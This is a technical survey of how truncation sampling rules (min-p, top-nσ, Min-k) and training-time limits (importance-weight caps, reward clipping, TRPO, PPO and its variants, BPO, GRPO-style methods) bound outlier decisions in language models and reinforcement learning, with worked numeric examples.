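Lowering the temperature often has the same effect as truncation. Li and colleagues had a model with half a billion parameters answer GSM8K questions by majority vote over eight attempts. It scored 31.6% with plain sampling at a temperature of 1 and 38.7% to 40.9% with various truncation rules. Plain sampling at 0.6 scored 41.3%. On tasks with one correct answer, it makes sense to choose the temperature first and add truncation if the model has to run at a high temperature. La Rosa's warning sign of a fragile model is that many more outputs hit the length limit at 1.3 than at 0.7, which can be checked without an answer key.

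Speed hardly matters when choosing among the rules. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured slowdowns of 2.7% to 3.7% relative to greedy decoding.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and variety, especially at high temperatures. At a temperature of 1.5, Mistral 7B solved 18.4% of GSM8K problems with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores at a temperature of 3 were 24.6% with min-p and 0.5% with top-p. GPQA questions have four options, however, so guessing would score about 25%. Min-p kept the model producing answers, but there is no sign that it preserved the model's knowledge. Top-p had the best GSM8K score in the comparison, 36.1% at a temperature of 0.7, and min-p was one point behind.

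Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories from 1 to 10, and 54 participants passed the attention checks. They reported that min-p consistently scored higher than top-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the ratings and found that the original report had left out the third that were for plain sampling. They ran twelve tests of min-p against plain sampling and top-p at the settings meant to give high variety. Five favoured min-p at the 5% significance level, but only one did after they corrected for running twelve tests. The original analysis had pooled all settings, including a top-p of 0.1, which removes nearly every token except the most likely one.

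Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second study with different top-p settings, and they say it reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues disagree. They argue from the same data that min-p came out ahead only under conditions where its own ratings were lower than under other conditions, so a user who wanted the best stories would not choose those conditions.

The critics also used about 6,000 GPU-hours to test the rules on GSM8K. They ran nine models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, at 31 temperatures and up to six settings per rule, then compared the best score each rule reached after an equal number of tries. Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reports that the choice of rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better on the other three. In a rerun with a different prompt format, min-p came out ahead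 on two Gemma 2 models.

Nguyen and colleagues respond that users commonly fix a temperature and then want the best rule for it, so rules should be compared at equal temperature. They also cite replications by other developers. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that there is weak evidence of a benefit at high temperatures.

Much of the disagreement is about what to hold fixed when comparing the methods. If users can set the temperature, or need a high one for variety, min-p is a better safeguard than top-p at the usual settings. If one person controls both the temperature and the cutoff and wants accuracy, the evidence gives no general reason to prefer min-p. La Rosa's results fit this reading, since the gains appeared only where temperature had already begun to degrade a model's output. The broader claim that min-p produces better stories has little support.

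### Cuts that don't depend on temperature

Top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature because dividing the logits by T also divides σ by T. In La Rosa's tests at temperatures up to 2, every model using top-nσ kept at least half the accuracy it had at 0.7. Ding and colleagues object that σ is calculated over the entire vocabulary, so thousands of irrelevant tokens influence the cutoff.

Their alternative, Min-k, looks for a sharp drop near the top of the ranking. It sorts the logits and computes, for each position i,

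$$w_i=\frac{l_{(i)}-l_{(i+1)}}{l_{(1)}-l_{(V)}}\cdot\frac1i$$

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The cut falls after the position with the largest w. Temperature divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same T, so it cancels. A fallback keeps more tokens when the logits are nearly flat. The fallback does not cancel in this way, so the program has to compute it before applying the temperature, as Ding and colleagues' algorithm does.

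For the five-token example, w is 0.159, 0.108, 0.167 and 0.031. The third value is the largest, so Min-k keeps three tokens. If the leading token's probability rose from 0.50 to 0.52 and the others shrank in proportion, the first value would become the largest and Min-k would keep only one token. A small change in the model's confidence can therefore remove every alternative to the leading token.

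Ding and colleagues compared the rules on GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Rule | Temperature 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k (k = 20) | 75.4% | 54.1% | 9.9% | 0% |
| Top-p (p = 0.9) | 76.3% | 46.6% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Min-p (m = 0.1) | 75.4% | 62.7% | 28.8% | 0% |
| Top-nσ (n = 1) | 75.4% | 73.7% | 72.6% | 73.8% |
| Min-k | 77.4% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.8% |

The top-k row shows that making the cutoff independent of temperature isn't enough. Top-k also keeps the same tokens at every temperature, but at a temperature of 10 the 20 tokens it keeps are almost equally likely, and most of them are wrong when only one token fits. Top-nσ and Min-k do well because they also keep very few tokens when the model is confident. In 200 comparisons, people showed no significant preference between those two, choosing Min-k 75 times and top-nσ 67 times, with 58 ties.

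*p-less Sampling* (2025) describes a rule that computes its cut-off from the whole token distribution at each step, so there is no parameter to set. The cut-off changes with temperature, but in tests on three models and five datasets, performance declined less at high temperatures than with the other methods.

At the temperatures most systems use, few models have the problem these designs solve. Top-p and min-p can also give a temperature-independent cut if they are applied before temperature scaling.

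### Words that people would have chosen

Truncation also removes good tokens. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how many by running 5,261 human-written texts (fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports) through five open models. At each position, they checked whether truncation would have kept the writer's actual next token.

Top-k excluded 18% of the writers' tokens at k = 10 and 8% at k = 50. Top-p excluded 29% at 0.6, 8% at 0.9 and 4% at 0.95. At 8%, a 500-token passage by a human writer contains about 40 tokens that the truncated model could not have chosen where the writer used them. Truncation mostly excludes words that carry meaning. In a separate test with three GPT-2 models, top-k at k = 10 excluded 42% of tokens from content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12% from function words, such as "the" and "of".

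The share of tokens in human text that a truncation rule excluded was close to the share of the models' probability it removed. People therefore choose these unlikely tokens about as often as the models would without truncation. But similar overall rates don't show that a model picks the right rare word at the right moment, and text starts to go wrong when a rare word is badly placed.

A probability floor excluded fewer human tokens than top-p while keeping a similar number of candidates. With an epsilon of 0.0003, the floor excluded 4.2% of human tokens and kept 91 candidates on average, compared with 8.8% and 86 for top-p at 0.9. A floor admits many candidates when the distribution is flat and few when it is peaked, while top-p adds candidates until their combined probability reaches a fixed total. Garcés Arias and colleagues measured only which words remain available under these floors,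 not the quality of the resulting text.

Truncation can cause wrong answers to factual questions. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that when the correct token is the name of something obscure, its probability may be no higher than that of noise, so any truncation rule may remove it.

### Likely tokens that do harm

Truncation selects tokens only by their probability. Suppose an agent that manages a server assigns a 97% probability to a command that wipes the wrong disk and 3% to one that first checks the disk's name. Min-p at 0.1 sets a floor of 9.7%, which removes the check and makes the wipe certain.

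A harmful text can also be rare without containing a rare token. If a model reaches a dangerous instruction only after choosing three tokens that each have a probability of 10%, the instruction appears once in 1,000 texts, as often as the harmful action in the three-action example. Min-p at 0.1 keeps all three tokens because its floor never exceeds 10%, and rescaling may make them more likely. So even among sampling accidents, truncation prevents only those that depend on an unlikely token.

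Greedy decoding is the strictest form of truncation, since it keeps only the most likely token at each step. In La Rosa's tests, Llama-3.1-8B still scored 54% on MMLU-Pro with greedy decoding, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 64%. The remaining errors come from the models' most likely tokens, so a stricter cut-off can't remove them. Truncation also can't remove a bad habit that training on a proxy reward has made likely. Nor does it restrain best-of-N sampling, which generates several complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

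## Limiting what one sample can change in training

Truncation acts on a finished policy, but other bounds act during training, when one unusual sample can dominate an update. Designers limit the weight of a sample, the size of a reward, or how far the policy can move before new data is collected. None of these limits corrects a faulty proxy reward. If the proxy overrates an action, the updates still move the policy towards that action, but more slowly.

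### Importance weighting

Collecting new data after every small change to a policy is expensive, so many algorithms reuse an older policy's actions and multiply each reward by its likelihood ratio, which is called importance weighting. If μ is the policy that collected the data and π is the target policy, the estimate of π's average reward from N samples is

$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_iR_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i)}{\mu(a_i)}$$

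The estimate is correct on average as long as μ gives some probability to every action that π can take.

Suppose the data policy takes an action with probability 0.001 and the target policy takes it with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 for that action and 0 for any other, so the target policy's true value is 0.5 and the action's importance weight is 500. In 37% of batches of 1,000 samples, the action never appears and the estimate is 0. In another 37%, it appears once and the estimate is 0.5. In the remaining 26%, it appears at least twice and the estimate is 1 or more. The estimate's standard deviation is about 0.5, as large as the true value.

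Replacing every weight above 10 with 10 cuts the standard deviation to 0.01, but it also biases the estimate by moving its expected value to 0.01. The root-mean-square error, which counts both noise and bias, therefore falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. The best cap here is about 250, which gives an error of 0.35. The best cap rises with the number of samples, because more data leave less noise to suppress. It would be about 45 with 100 samples and about 495 with 100,000.

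### Choosing the cap

The best caps depend on the true value, which is the quantity being estimated. In practice, people usually tune the cap on the data. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) instead derives a threshold from the mean squared error. It deals with learning from past records, such as which patients got which treatment and how they fared.

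Their estimator starts from a model's prediction of the outcome under the treatment that the new policy g would choose. If the patient actually received that treatment, it adds a weighted correction for the model's error:

$$\hat\mu(X,g(X))+w\,\mathbf 1\{w\le\tau\}\,\mathbf 1\{g(X)=D\}\,\bigl(Y-\hat\mu(X,g(X))\bigr)$$

X is the patient's characteristics, D the treatment received, Y the outcome, and w is 1 divided by the probability that such a patient received treatment g(X). When w exceeds the threshold τ, the correction disappears altogether and the estimate relies on the model. For outcomes between 0 and M, the mean squared error is at most

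$$M^2\left(\Pr(w>\tau)^2+\frac2N\,\mathbb E\bigl[w\,\mathbf 1\{w\le\tau\}\bigr]+\frac2N\right)$$

The first term is the possible bias from dropping corrections, and the other terms are noise. Suppose w is 2 for 90% of patients and 1,000 for the rest. With 1,000 records, dropping the large weights gives a bound of 0.016M², compared with 0.206M² for keeping them. With 100,000 records, dropping them gives 0.010M² and keeping them gives 0.002M², so keeping them is better.

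A bad estimate matters most when an algorithm uses it to choose a policy, because, as in the optimizer's curse, choosing the highest estimate favors overestimates. In a toy example by Liu and colleagues, the estimate for a policy that the data rarely cover is so noisy that the algorithm chooses it over a better policy 36.5% of the time. When they used their method to target insurance products, it achieved a higher expected profit than the baselines.

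ACER, a 2016 algorithm that learns from stored experience, also uses a learned model to estimate the contribution of the weight that a cap removes, and adds it back. In the example above, a cap of 10 removes 98% of the weight of 500. If the model correctly values the action at 1, the added term is 0.5 × 0.98 × 1 = 0.49, which with the capped estimate of 0.01 gives the correct total of 0.5. If the model values the action at 0.2, the total is only 0.11. The bias therefore depends on the model's error, which may be large because this action appears in only about one in 1,000 samples.

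### Weights over many steps

For a sequence of actions, the exact correction is the product of their ratios. The product of fifty ratios is about 9,100 if each is 1.2, and about 0.000014 if each is 0.8. *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* explains that these products give the exact gradient estimate such high variance that practical algorithms need an approximation.

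Retrace, an algorithm from *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2016), caps each ratio at 1:

$$c_t=\lambda\min\left(1,\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)$$

Retrace learns how much reward to expect after each action, and corrects each estimate with the prediction errors from later steps. It multiplies each later error by all the factors c in between, and uses λ, which is at most 1, to make distant errors count less. The product never exceeds 1. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (2021), this keeps an exponentially large factor out of the variance.

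Retrace avoids the bias of the first example because its weights multiply prediction errors instead of rewards. Once the estimates are correct, those errors average to zero regardless of the weights. The estimates therefore converge to the correct values for any pair of policies.

Retrace's clipping can slow learning. With λ = 1, it gives a ratio of 0.2 followed by one of 5 a weight of 0.2, although their product is 1. *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) points out that no later ratio can undo such a cut. It proposes weights that depend on the whole sequence of past actions and proves that several such rules converge.

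### Clipping rewards

A very large reward can distort an update as much as a very large weight. From 2013, DeepMind trained deep Q-network agents to play dozens of Atari games with very different scoring. It clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which let the same training settings work across games. Clipping also changed the agents' goal from scoring highly to scoring often. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, for example, a pellet worth 10 points and a ghost worth 200 both count as 1.

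Reward clipping remained in use after the work on Atari games. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the standard PPO code rescales rewards and then clips them, usually at ±5 or ±10.

Reward clipping can encourage the outlier decisions it is meant to prevent. Suppose an action earns 2 in 99.9% of cases and loses 3,000 in the rest. Its average reward is about −1. After clipping at ±10, its average is 1.99, so training prefers it to a safe action that always earns 1. Clipping has hidden the size of the loss, which the policy needed to learn to avoid the action. Dividing all rewards by a positive constant preserves the ranking of policies, but the rare loss remains an outlier in the gradient. Clipping rewards is reasonable when only their sign matters or when the extreme values are measurement errors.

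### TRPO: a limit on the average change

The *advantage* A of an action is the total reward expected after it, minus the total expected from that state under the old policy. An update that raises the probability of actions with positive advantage should help, but the old policy's advantages are a reliable guide only for policies close to it. TRPO therefore limits how far each update can go. In the notation of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, it solves

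$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E\left[r(\theta)A\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\left[D_{KL}(\pi_{old}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\right]\le\delta$$

where r(θ) is the likelihood ratio of the new policy to the old one. The KL divergence here averages over the old policy's actions, and the outer average runs over the states in the batch.

The theory behind TRPO offers a stronger guarantee than the algorithm delivers. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, give the bound. The new policy's performance is at least the old policy's, plus the predicted gain, minus C times the largest KL divergence in any state, with

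$$C=\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_{s,a}|A(s,a)|$$

The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. At a common value of 0.99, the penalty coefficient C is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so using the penalty as written would allow only tiny steps. TRPO limits the average divergence instead, which allows useful steps but gives up the strict guarantee.

An average limit is loose for rare actions. In the three-action example, with δ = 0.01, a single update can raise the harmful action's probability from 0.001 to 0.0135, a likelihood ratio of 13.5, by taking probability from the ordinary action.

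TRPO is also awkward to run because it needs an approximate second-order optimisation at each update. Schulman and colleagues note that it doesn't work with some common network designs, such as ones where the policy and value estimate share parameters.

### PPO: clipping the ratio

PPO gets a similar effect from ordinary gradient steps. It collects a batch with the current policy, then passes over the batch several times in small steps. All ratios start at 1 and drift as the policy changes. For each sample PPO maximises

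$$\min\bigl(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

With ε = 0.2, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The possible cases are as follows.

| Advantage | Ratio r | rA | Clipped term | Objective | Effect on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises it |
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Raises it |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
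| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | Lowers it |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers it |
| −1 | 50 | −50 | −1.2 | −50 | Lowers it, with great force |

In PPO with a clip range of 0.2, a sample's term in the objective becomes constant once a good action is more than 1.2 times as likely as it was under the old policy, or a bad action is less than 0.8 times as likely. The gradient of that term is then zero, so the sample no longer pushes the policy further in that direction.

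The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way, as in the first row and the last two. Without it, the objective would also be constant for a good action whose ratio had fallen to 0.5, so that sample could not help reverse the mistake. When Wang and colleagues removed the minimum, training failed on every task they tried.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39, because on one task training produced a policy much worse than random.

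Of 49 Atari games, PPO learned fastest on 30 and ACER on 18. By the end of training, ACER was ahead on 28 games and PPO on 19. ACER, which caps importance weights, was therefore competitive with PPO on final performance, although PPO was much simpler.

### The case PPO leaves unbounded

The gradient of rA is rA∇log π, so each sample's gradient is scaled by the ratio r. In the last row of the table, the sample's gradient is 50 times as large as it would be at a ratio of 1. Clipping does not reduce it, because the minimum is the unclipped term.

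This case is rare when all the data come from the policy's latest version, since ratios then start at 1. It's a practical problem in large distributed systems, whose data come from many older versions. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a system on up to 600,000 processor cores to train agents for the video game *Honor of Kings*. They added a second limit for samples with negative advantage:

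$$\max\Bigl(\min\bigl(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A\bigr),\ cA\Bigr),\qquad c>1$$

The *dual-clip* version limits the effect of any one sample by making the objective constant beyond c. If c is 3, the objective for a ratio of 50 and an advantage of −1 is −3 instead of −50. Because the objective is constant there, the sample contributes no gradient to make a bad action less likely, even though that action has become 50 times as likely. The action becomes less likely only if other samples move the policy that way, or after a fresh batch resets the ratio to 1. Capping the gradient at its size for a ratio of 3 would limit the sample's effect without removing it.

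The agents later beat top professional players in one-on-one games. Many design choices contributed to that success, so it is weak evidence that dual clipping helps. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022) compared the two methods directly and found dual clipping slightly better than plain PPO. Dual clipping is worth using when the data are old, but there is little reason to expect it to help much otherwise.

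### Ratios outside the interval

PPO's ratios can move outside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, although people often describe PPO as keeping them inside it. Wang and colleagues measured the ratios after each update on a set of simulated control tasks. The upper limit was 1.2, but the largest ratios exceeded 4 on every task. On three tasks, more than 30% of the ratios were outside the interval.

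Clipping removes a sample's own incentive to push its ratio further out, but all samples share the same network parameters. Suppose a good action in one state has reached a ratio of 1.25. Its own gradient is now zero, but similar actions in nearby states may still have ratios of 1.1, and raising their probabilities raises this one as well. Wang and colleagues prove that a ratio outside the interval moves still further out under a small enough step whenever

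$$\bigl\langle\nabla\hat L,\ \nabla r\bigr\rangle A>0$$

where L̂ is the objective summed over the batch. In words, the step that is best for the whole batch also pushes this ratio outwards. Across their tasks, this condition held for 25% to 45% of samples. Momentum, by which an optimiser carries earlier gradients into later steps, can have the same effect.

Engstrom and colleagues add that the first step of each update is the same as it would be without clipping, because all ratios equal 1 at that point. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective, and a large enough step can carry ratios far past the limit before clipping has any effect.

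In the same experiments, the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed low for well-tuned PPO, even while the largest ratios exceeded the limit. Preventing outliers depends more on controlling those extremes than on controlling the average.

PPO could also miss large policy changes even if clipping worked perfectly on every sample, because it can clip only the ratios of actions in the batch. In the three-action example, suppose a batch contains only ordinary actions and their ratio stays at 1. The other 0.1 of probability could then move entirely to the harmful action, raising its ratio to 100, and no ratio in the batch would change. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that the KL divergence can be infinite while the sampled ratio stays inside the clipping interval.

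### How much clipping contributes

If clipping doesn't enforce the limit, it might not be what makes PPO work. Engstrom and colleagues examined the standard PPO code and found nine changes that the original paper barely mentions or omits, including reward scaling, a learning rate that declines over training, and a cap of 0.5 on the length of the gradient. They then trained at least 80 agents for each combination of algorithm and task, with and without these changes.

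| Method | Code-level extras | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping | Tuned | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On Hopper, the extra code used around PPO's clipped objective improved PPO by 17% and TRPO by 21%, while the choice between the two algorithms changed results by at most 5%. With the extra code, TRPO did better than PPO on Humanoid. Much of PPO's reported advantage over TRPO therefore came from this code.

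Their claim that clipping is unnecessary is weaker. PPO without clipping matched the full version on Humanoid and came close on Hopper, but on Walker2d the full version scored 15% higher. Wang and colleagues concluded the opposite after training failed on all tasks in their own tests when they removed clipping or widened ε to 0.6.

The learning rate probably explains much of this disagreement. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings for the unclipped version, and on the three tasks the best policy learning rates they found were between 13% and 20% of those for standard PPO. The smaller steps partly replaced clipping. Schulman and colleagues held such settings fixed when they removed clipping, and got the score of −0.39. The evidence fits the view that something has to restrain the update, and that clipping is convenient because it works with a wider range of settings.

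### Rare actions that deserve to become common

A ratio limit allows the smallest absolute changes in probability for rare actions. With ε = 0.2, an action with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 in one update, while one with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. This slows the growth of rare actions equally, whether they are harmful or good. Wang and colleagues argue that the limit can trap a policy in a poor solution if the best action starts with a low probability. On most of their tasks, policies trained with a clipping rule triggered by the KL divergence learned faster and stayed more random than those trained with one triggered by the ratio.

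*PPO-CMA* (2018) reports that in continuous control, clipping keeps a Gaussian policy from moving too far from bad actions when training passes over one batch repeatedly. But the policy's spread can still shrink too early, and it then stops discovering better actions. The common remedy, a bonus for randomness, can push actions towards their limits, as happened with the muscle-controlled leg.

### Pulling the ratio back

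Wang and colleagues tried a direct repair that they call rollback. Beyond the limit, the objective slopes back down instead of going flat. For a positive advantage it becomes

$$\bigl(-\alpha r+(1+\alpha)(1+\epsilon)\bigr)A,\qquad r\ge1+\epsilon$$

With α = 0.3, ε = 0.2 and an advantage of 1, the objective falls from 1.2 at the limit to 1.11 at a ratio of 1.5, so maximizing it now moves the sample's ratio back toward the limit. As α grows without bound, the policy that maximizes this objective stays inside the interval everywhere.

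Rollback lowered the share of ratios outside the interval and improved PPO on most of the control tasks, raising the average reward on Walker2d from 3,276 to 3,850. A version that combines rollback with a limit on the KL divergence reached 4,085. Plain rollback did not significantly improve results on Atari games, possibly because tightening a ratio limit also tightens the restriction on rare actions.

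### Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning*, begin with the constraint that people wrongly attribute to PPO and work out which policy is best under it. They maximise the same predicted gain as TRPO, but require

$$1-\epsilon\le\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\le1+\epsilon\quad\text{for all }s,a$$

where π₀ is the policy before the update. The objective is linear in the probabilities, so the best policy pushes ratios to the ends of the interval. Any probability it adds to some actions must come from others. The solution is therefore to multiply the better half of the old policy's probability by 1 + ε and the worse half by 1 − ε, with the median value as the dividing line.

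For example, if four equally likely actions have values 1, 2, 3 and 10, their median is 2.5. With ε = 0.2, the ratios are 0.8, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2, and the average value rises from 4 to 4.5. The action worth 10 gains no more probability than the one worth 3. This defends against estimation outliers, because an exaggerated value can't give an action a larger increase.

An exact split into halves isn't always possible, as when one action has most of the probability. Ao and colleagues handle this by adding a smoothing term of strength λ. Their first theorem gives the best policy as

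$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\left(1+\epsilon\tanh\frac{\tilde A}{2\lambda}\right)\pi_0(a\mid s)$$

where Ã is the action's value minus a smoothed median, set so that the probabilities sum to 1. Their second theorem guarantees that this policy's expected total reward η is no lower than before:

$$\eta(\pi^*)\ge\eta(\pi_0)+\epsilon\,\mathbb E\left[\tilde A\tanh\frac{\tilde A}{2\lambda}\right]$$

The added term can't be negative, because Ã and its tanh always have the same sign. This makes the guarantee cleaner than the one in the theory behind TRPO, which subtracts a penalty for any change to the policy.

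However, the guarantee applies only to the reward used in training. In the three-action example, with the proxy reward and ε = 0.2, the best policy raises the probability of the good action to 0.1188 and of the harmful one to 0.0012, and lowers that of the ordinary one to 0.88. The average proxy reward rises from 1.108 to about 1.130, as guaranteed. The true value changes by 0.0196 − 0.0002H, so it falls whenever H exceeds 98.

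A neural network usually can't represent π* exactly. The practical algorithm, bounded policy optimization (BPO), therefore trains the network to come close, by minimising

$$|A|\cdot\left|\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}-\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\right|$$

This loss rises again once the ratio passes the target, so the sample's gradient pulls the ratio back, as it does under rollback. Ao and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the network's policy, but they subtract several error terms from it, some of which depend on the worst mismatch in any state and generally can't be computed. BPO's constraint has therefore become a penalty again, which discourages ratios outside the interval but doesn't forbid them.

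BPO also does not limit how large one sample's gradient can be. For a sample with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 50, BPO gives the same gradient as PPO, which is 50 times the gradient at a ratio of 1. Ao and colleagues describe PPO's loss as flat everywhere outside the clipping interval, which leaves out this case, although the formulas in their proof include it. A system that trains on old data would still need something like dual clipping.

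In tests, BPO mostly matched or beat PPO.

| Task | BPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,871 | 4,230 |
| Humanoid | 1,570 | 781 |
| Hopper | 3,505 | 2,498 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 362 |
| Breakout | 375 | 360 |
| Pong | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| Boxing | 94.7 | 95.7 |
| Asterix | 11,248 | 9,472 |

The Humanoid result varied widely between runs, and soft actor-critic scored far higher on that task, at 6,806. In simulations of four walking robots on rough ground, BPO clearly beat PPO on one humanoid, did slightly better on two other robots, and trained more smoothly on all four. Its ratios were also more stable, most visibly on tasks where it outperformed PPO. Replacing the median with the mean made little difference to the final result, so the gain seems to come from the pull back towards the target. BPO is a reasonable first choice where PPO trains erratically, but its theorem doesn't justify treating the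 ratio as bounded.

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models, with a penalty that grows with the square of the ratio's distance from 1. For a single sample, the optimal ratio is also 1 + ε or 1 − ε.

All these methods measure the ratio from the policy before the latest update, so even a perfectly enforced limit would let small changes accumulate. Ao and colleagues' analysis also covers unequal limits. If the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 5, the best policy is generally a quantilizer, which keeps the top-scoring fifth of the old policy's probability, multiplies it by 5 and drops the rest. Measuring the ratio from a fixed trusted policy π₀ instead of the latest one stops the limit from drifting.

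## Ratio clipping in language-model training

A language model takes one action per token, so a single answer can contain thousands of actions. The reward usually arrives only at the end, when a program checks the answer or another model grades it. Developers applied PPO's clipping to language models almost unchanged, although it clips each token's probability ratio separately. A fixed limit on this ratio lets a rare token's probability rise far less than a common one's, and limiting each token separately barely limits how much the probability of the whole text can change. The generation and training software can also assign different probabilities to the same text.

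### GRPO

Most current methods start from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which dates from 2024. For each prompt, the old policy writes a group of responses. If response i earns reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each token in a correct response gets 1.73 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO then applies PPO's clipped objective to every token's ratio. It needs no second network to predict rewards, but it doesn't assign credit to individual tokens, so a harmless "therefore" in a wrong answer gets the same negative advantage as the mistake.

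As in other uses of PPO, clipping matters only when training takes several steps on one batch. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes eight steps on each batch, using 64 of the batch's 512 responses for each step.

### Rare tokens and the upper limit

With an upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, a token of probability 0.01 loses its gradient once its probability reaches 0.012. A token of probability 0.9 never reaches the limit, because its probability would have to rise to 1.08. As with PPO in general, the limit can keep training from finding a better solution that starts out unlikely.

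The usual measure of lost exploration is *entropy*, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many tokens and zero when it always picks the same one. *DAPO* (2025) reports that entropy dropped quickly under both PPO and GRPO, until the responses in some groups were nearly identical. Identical responses receive the same reward, so their advantages are zero and they contribute nothing to the GRPO update. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it. With symmetric limits the first effect is stronger, even when the rewards are random, so some of the lost variety comes from the clipping rule rather than from what the model has learned about the task.

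DAPO's remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit on the ratio to 1.28. It leaves the lower limit at 0.8 because a looser one would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) lists Clip-Higher among three methods that reduced the loss of entropy to varying degrees. In tests by Li, Wang and colleagues on three maths contests, Clip-Higher raised average accuracy by 2 to 3 points on three models and lowered it by 0.7 points on a fourth.

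Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* that Clip-Higher does little for the tokens it is meant to help. A token with probability 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012, while a token at 0.8 can reach 1 instead of 0.96. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DAPO, entropy grew without control. Despite the extra randomness, the model solved fewer problems in AIME 2025, a US high-school contest, than one trained with GRPO (40% compared with 53%, given 128 attempts per problem).

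### Limits that depend on the token's probability

Cai and colleagues start from an approximation to the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one:

$$D_{KL}\approx\tfrac12\sum_a p(a)\,(r(a)-1)^2$$

where p is the old probability and r the ratio. At a ratio of 1.2, a token of probability 0.8 contributes 0.016 to this sum and a token of probability 0.01 contributes 0.0002. Their method, RIPO (Riemannian isometric policy optimization), gives every token the same budget δ, with the factor of ½ absorbed into it:

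$$|r-1|\le\sqrt{\delta/p}$$

BandPO (band-constrained policy optimization) takes the largest and smallest ratios that one token could have while the whole distribution stays within a divergence of δ. At those extremes all the other tokens change by the same factor, so the limits are the two solutions of

$$p\,f(r)+(1-p)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-rp}{1-p}\right)=\delta$$

where f determines the divergence. For TRPO's KL divergence, f(u) = u − 1 − ln u, and the program has to search for the solutions or look them up. The chi-squared divergence, which is the average under the new policy of the ratio minus one, has f(u) = (u − 1)² and gives limits of 1 ± √(δ(1 − p)/p). For rare tokens that is almost RIPO's rule.

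The table shows how far a good token can rise before it loses its gradient, at the settings from the main experiments.

| Rule | From 0.01 | From 0.5 | From 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 1.2 | 0.012 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Clip-Higher, 1.28 | 0.013 | 0.64 | 1 |
| RIPO, δ = 0.05 | 0.032 | 0.66 | 1 |
| BandPO with KL, δ = 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

Cai and colleagues present RIPO as stricter than PPO on common tokens, which is true at the δ of 0.02 in their worked example. At a δ of 0.05, RIPO's limit is at least 1.22 for every token, which makes it looser than PPO everywhere. Some of RIPO's advantage over GRPO may come from the looser limit.

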